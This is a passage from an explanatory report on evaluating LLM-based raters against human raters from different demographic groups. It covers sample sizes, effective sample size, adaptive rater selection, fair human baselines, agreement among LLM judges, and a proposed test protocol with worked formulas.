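where *σ* is the standard deviation. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a difference of 0.3 points, this is 2 × 7.84 × 1.44 / 0.09, or about 250 ratings per group. A full one-point difference would take only 23.

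Even 250 ratings per group per image aren't enough to search 1,000 images for disagreements. At the 5% level, about 50 images would show a "significant" difference by chance if the two groups agreed about everything. Limiting the chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 images to 5% raises the requirement to about 770 ratings.

Most developers could not afford this. DIVE's raters received $22.50 for about 50 images, or 45 cents per image. At that rate, 250 ratings of a single image from each of 30 groups would cost about $3,400.

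### Averages over many items

Measuring the average difference between two groups over many items takes fewer ratings than measuring the difference on each item, because chance errors on different items tend to cancel out. If every rating came from a different person, 250 ratings per group in total would be enough to measure the average difference, even with only one rating per group on each image. Measuring the difference on each of 1,000 images separately would take 250,000 ratings per group.

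In practice, each person rates many items, and a strict person is strict about most of them. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent ratings the data are worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of ratings per person, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in an item's ratings that comes from differences in how strict people are in general. If *ρ* is 0.2 and each person rates 50 images, the denominator is 10.8. The roughly 1,070 ratings from one intersectional group in DIVE are then equivalent to about 100 independent ratings, too few to detect a 0.3-point difference between two such groups. Men and women each gave about 16,000 ratings, equivalent to nearly 1,500 independent ones, which is enough to detect a 0.12-point difference between them.

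Under these assumptions, a study needs about 2,700 ratings per group, from 54 people who rate 50 images each, to detect an average difference of 0.3. Asking the same people to rate more images would hardly help, because each person's general strictness would still affect the average.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this dependence. They used real human ratings to simulate two models. One model's answers were a fresh sample of those ratings, and the other's were a similar sample with 30% of the answers randomly altered. They checked how much data a statistical test needed to show that the first model was better.

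On DICES-350, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new people for every conversation. It rose to 0.045 when the same people rated every conversation, as they had in reality. For two measures that compare whole distributions, the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100, so a total of 1,000 ratings would cover 10 conversations instead of 25. In a toxicity dataset where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

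These results support recruiting more people, but they don't justify testing a safety rater on only 10 conversations, because so few would cover very few kinds of harm. The simulated errors were also random, whereas a real rater may make most of its mistakes about one group or topic.

Differences that run in opposite directions on different items can still cancel out in an average. A reasonable compromise is to choose types of content in advance, such as images with ethnic stereotypes, and average within each type.

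Testing needs more ratings per item than training does. During training, a model combines information from thousands of similar items, so it can learn from single ratings even though each is a poor estimate of a group's view. Bisharat and colleagues found, for example, that one random rating per comment was enough to calibrate a model. DIVE's one rating per group per image is therefore less of a problem for training a rater than for checking its output for a particular image.

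### Choosing whom to ask next

If the budget is limited, developers can ask more people from the groups that a model represents worst. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* tests such a method, called perspective-driven inference. The method estimates each group's average rating over a set of texts by combining a language model's ratings with a small number of human ones, but it doesn't train a rater.

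The method starts by collecting human ratings at random. For each, the software calculates the squared difference between the model's rating and the person's, then learns to predict this error from the person's demographics. In later batches, it gives people with a higher predicted error a higher chance of being asked. The simplest form of the final estimate for a group is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{H}_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(H_i - \hat{H}_i)\right]$$

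where *Ĥ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's rating, *H<sub>i</sub>* is the human rating, *π<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of collecting that human rating, and *ξ<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if it was collected and 0 if not. A rating with a 10% chance of collection counts ten times, because it stands in for nine similar ones that nobody collected. This keeps deliberate oversampling from biasing the result.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-5.2 and a budget of 200 human ratings out of 1,000. People aged 50 and over had the largest errors on both tasks, so the method collected more of their ratings, 12.2 on average instead of 9.2 for politeness and 25.8 instead of 21.6 for offensiveness. These are the average errors in percentage points:

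| Task | How raters were chosen | Aged 50 and over | All three age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | At random | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Politeness | By predicted error | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness | At random | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Offensiveness | By predicted error | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The method helped the oldest group but worsened the average across groups. For offensiveness, the error for people under 35 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points, even though the method collected only about two fewer ratings from them. The unequal weights may have added noise.

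For older people, most of the improvement on offensiveness came from having any human ratings at all. GPT-5.2 alone was off by at least 24.5 points for this group. Random sampling reduced the error to 5.6, and choosing raters adaptively, by predicted error, reduced it only to 5.2. On politeness, the adaptive method barely improved on GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt and no human ratings, which had an error of 11.5 for the group.

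The method also has trouble with groups whose members disagree with each other, because their disagreement raises the squared error too. Suppose a model gives one text a 4 and everyone in a group gives it a 3. For another group, the model gives a 3, half the members give a 2, and half give a 4. The squared error is 1 for both groups, even though the model matches the second group's mean exactly. The method would collect extra ratings from both. Those ratings are partly useful for the second group, since a divided group's mean takes more ratings to estimate, but a high predicted error could mean either that the model misjudges a group or that the group is split.

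People from oversampled groups also do more of the work, which often means reading offensive material. The paper recommends telling them this and paying them accordingly.

### Passing overall and failing a group

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a language model can replace a human rater. For each item, the test draws three human ratings and makes a copy of the set in which the model's rating replaces one of them. It then uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement among the three people with agreement in the panel that includes the model. It repeats this 300 times with resampled items and ratings.

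The model passes if the loss of agreement stays within a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. The margin is 10% of the human disagreement by default. Alpha in DICES-350 is 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.80 and the mixed panel's alpha may fall by up to 0.08. Unlike earlier tests, this one doesn't require the same people to rate every item.

Of the 11 models that Omar and colleagues tested on DICES-350, four passed when the human ratings came from the whole pool: Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma passed in all 13. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

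Omar and colleagues showed why a pooled test can miss such failures by simulating a large and a small group with different views. A model that rated like the large group usually passed the pooled test, while one that rated like the small group rarely did, because it disagreed with most of the people on each panel.

The failures among Latinx raters are weak evidence of a problem with these models, though. The models that failed all missed the threshold only slightly. If a good automated rater had a 95% chance of passing in each group and the results were independent, it would pass in all 13 only 51% of the time. The groups overlap, so the true figure would be different, but failing in one group out of 13 can easily happen by chance.

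The passes have limits too. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that rates at random can pass when people hardly agree. Eight of the 13 groups fall below 0.2, but the passes aren't meaningless, because no group falls below 0.1, the level at which random ratings began to pass in simulations. Each model also gave only one rating per conversation, which the researchers compared with every group's ratings. Gemma's result therefore shows that one set of ratings was acceptable for all the groups, not that Gemma could distinguish between them.

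The group version needs about 100 items, each with at least three ratings from the group. DIVE could support it for each of its five ethnic groups, since each group has about six ratings per image, but not for its 30 intersectional groups.

### A fair human baseline

Developers often measure how well an automated rater agrees with the average or median of several people's ratings, then compare that with how well two individuals agree. This favors the automated rater, because a median of six ratings is less noisy than one person's rating and therefore easier to match.

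He and colleagues measured the effect on their 400 commit messages, using the six people's ratings of how well each message explained the reason for a change. For a fairer baseline, the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five. These are the alpha values:

| Messages | GPT-4 and the median | Pairs of people | One person and the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
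| The 200 most disputed | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 does slightly worse than people overall against the fairer baseline in the last column. Its 0.06 lead over that baseline on disputed messages isn't statistically significant. Comparing the first two columns instead makes GPT-4 seem better than people.

Even that lead may come partly from how the researchers selected the disputed messages. They chose messages on which these six people disagreed, which guarantees low agreement among the six but not between them and GPT-4. When some raters selected the messages and others provided the comparison, the lead fell to 0.03.

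A similar test on summaries of computer code used a person in place of the automated judge. On summaries that the other two raters disagreed about, this person appeared to beat them by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. An apparent lead over people on such items is therefore not evidence of superhuman judgment. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still did significantly worse than the fairer human baseline in every comparison that covered a full set of items.

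### The choice of human raters

A fair baseline still depends on which people provide it. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analyzed comparisons of chatbot responses that two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each judged. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups preferred opposite responses 9.2% of the time. Their verdicts differed 23.6% of the time, counting cases where only one group called a tie.

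Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. The two experts disagreed on about half of all comparisons in the dataset, so two pairs of experts would also sometimes reach opposite unanimous verdicts. Comparing two pairs from the same pool would show how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise.

The reversals did not change the ranking of the six chatbots, which was the same for experts and crowdworkers. But Jha estimates that with ten chatbots spread over the same range of scores, switching between experts and crowdworkers would change the ranking 86% of the time. Even when the ranking is stable, the reversals still matter to a developer who trains a reward model on the individual verdicts.

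Three LLM judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If a judge is said to agree with humans 50% of the time, that figure therefore depends partly on whom the developers hired. The same applies to demographic groups, so developers who publish an agreement figure should say who the raters were.

### When LLM raters agree with each other

Agreement between language models is not a reliable check on their ratings, because models trained on similar data can share the same mistakes. If ten models all fail to recognize a slur and rate a comment 1, they agree perfectly, but their average is just as wrong as each individual rating. Developers may still be tempted to rely on such agreement because running a second model is much cheaper than recruiting people.

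Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with people on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each answer. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters:

| Quality rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
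| Task quality (meeting checkable requirements) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, which the researchers class as subjective, the models agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but the models agreed much less with people. On task quality, where a rater could check the requirements, most of that gap disappeared. The task-quality result also shows the problem with pooled labels, because comparing each model with the average of all three people raises its correlation from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between two people.

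Adding more models doesn't help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models to estimate the distribution of human answers on three language tasks. The models' combined answers were about as accurate as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human answers per item. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

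Using consistency as evidence that a rater represents different groups is especially risky. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the safety of prompts together with demographic descriptions, and collected no new human ratings. They report high reliability (0.87, where 1 is perfect) and low sensitivity to demographics, and conclude that such evaluation can be "scalable and demographically robust". But a model that ignored the descriptions would also produce both results, so they don't establish whether the ratings match those of any group.

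### A test protocol

A test of whether an automated rater represents several groups should use new items and new people, since a model may recognize people from its training data by their demographics. For five broad groups, a developer could recruit 55 new people per group, choose 100 new items, and have each person rate 50 of them. Each item would then have about 27 ratings from each group, giving each group's average rating of an item a standard error of 0.23, and the study could detect an average difference of about 0.3 between two groups. Paying the 275 people at DIVE's rate would cost about $6,200.

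Setting aside part of an existing dataset is cheaper but leaves few ratings for testing. If a developer keeps a fifth of DIVE's raters and a fifth of its images out of training, only 4% of the ratings pair a new person with a new image. That is about 1,280 ratings, or 43 per intersectional group. If the automated rater needs some of a person's past ratings to make predictions, those ratings should come from images outside the test set.

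The developer should then calculate the error for each group separately and subtract that group's noise floor. For predictions of group means, the corrected squared error is

$$E_g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(p_{ig} - m_{ig})^2 - \frac{s_{ig}^2}{n_{ig}}\right]$$

where *p<sub>ig</sub>* is the prediction for group *g* on item *i*, *m<sub>ig</sub>* is the average of the group's *n<sub>ig</sub>* ratings, and *s<sub>ig</sub>*² is their sample variance. With a standard deviation of 1.2, even a perfect rater would have an uncorrected error of 0.21 for a group with seven ratings per item and 0.05 for a group with 27. Without the correction, the rater would look biased against the smaller group.

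A human baseline makes the automated rater's errors easier to interpret. The developer can leave out one member of the group at a time and compare both that person's ratings and the automated rater's with the average of the remaining members' ratings.

A low error for every group still doesn't show that the rater distinguishes between them. To test that, the developer can deliberately swap the groups, comparing the predictions for women with men's ratings and the reverse. If *p<sub>W</sub>* and *p<sub>M</sub>* are the predictions for an item and *m<sub>W</sub>* and *m<sub>M</sub>* are the real means, swapping the groups increases the total squared error by exactly

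$$2\,(p_W - p_M)(m_W - m_M)$$

Suppose women's mean rating for an item is 3.0 and men's is 2.6, and the automated rater predicts 2.9 and 2.7. The total squared error is 0.02, and it rises by 0.16 to 0.18 if the two predictions are swapped. A rater that gives both groups the same score shows no increase, however accurate it is. Chance errors in the human means don't bias this measure, because they are unrelated to the predictions and average out over many items.

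A rater could pass this control by adding 0.2 to every prediction for women. To check whether it can predict which items divide the groups, the developer should subtract the average difference from both the predicted and the real differences, then repeat the calculation. The developer can also shuffle people's group labels many times to see how large the result could be by chance.

The developer should report the worst group's error next to the average and decide in advance how large an error is acceptable. The worst group's measured error usually overstates its true error. If 30 groups had the same true error and independent measurements, the worst would still look about two standard errors worse than the average. The developer can estimate the uncertainty by resampling human raters, keeping each person's ratings together, and should test the worst group again on a new sample before concluding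 that the automated rater fails that group.
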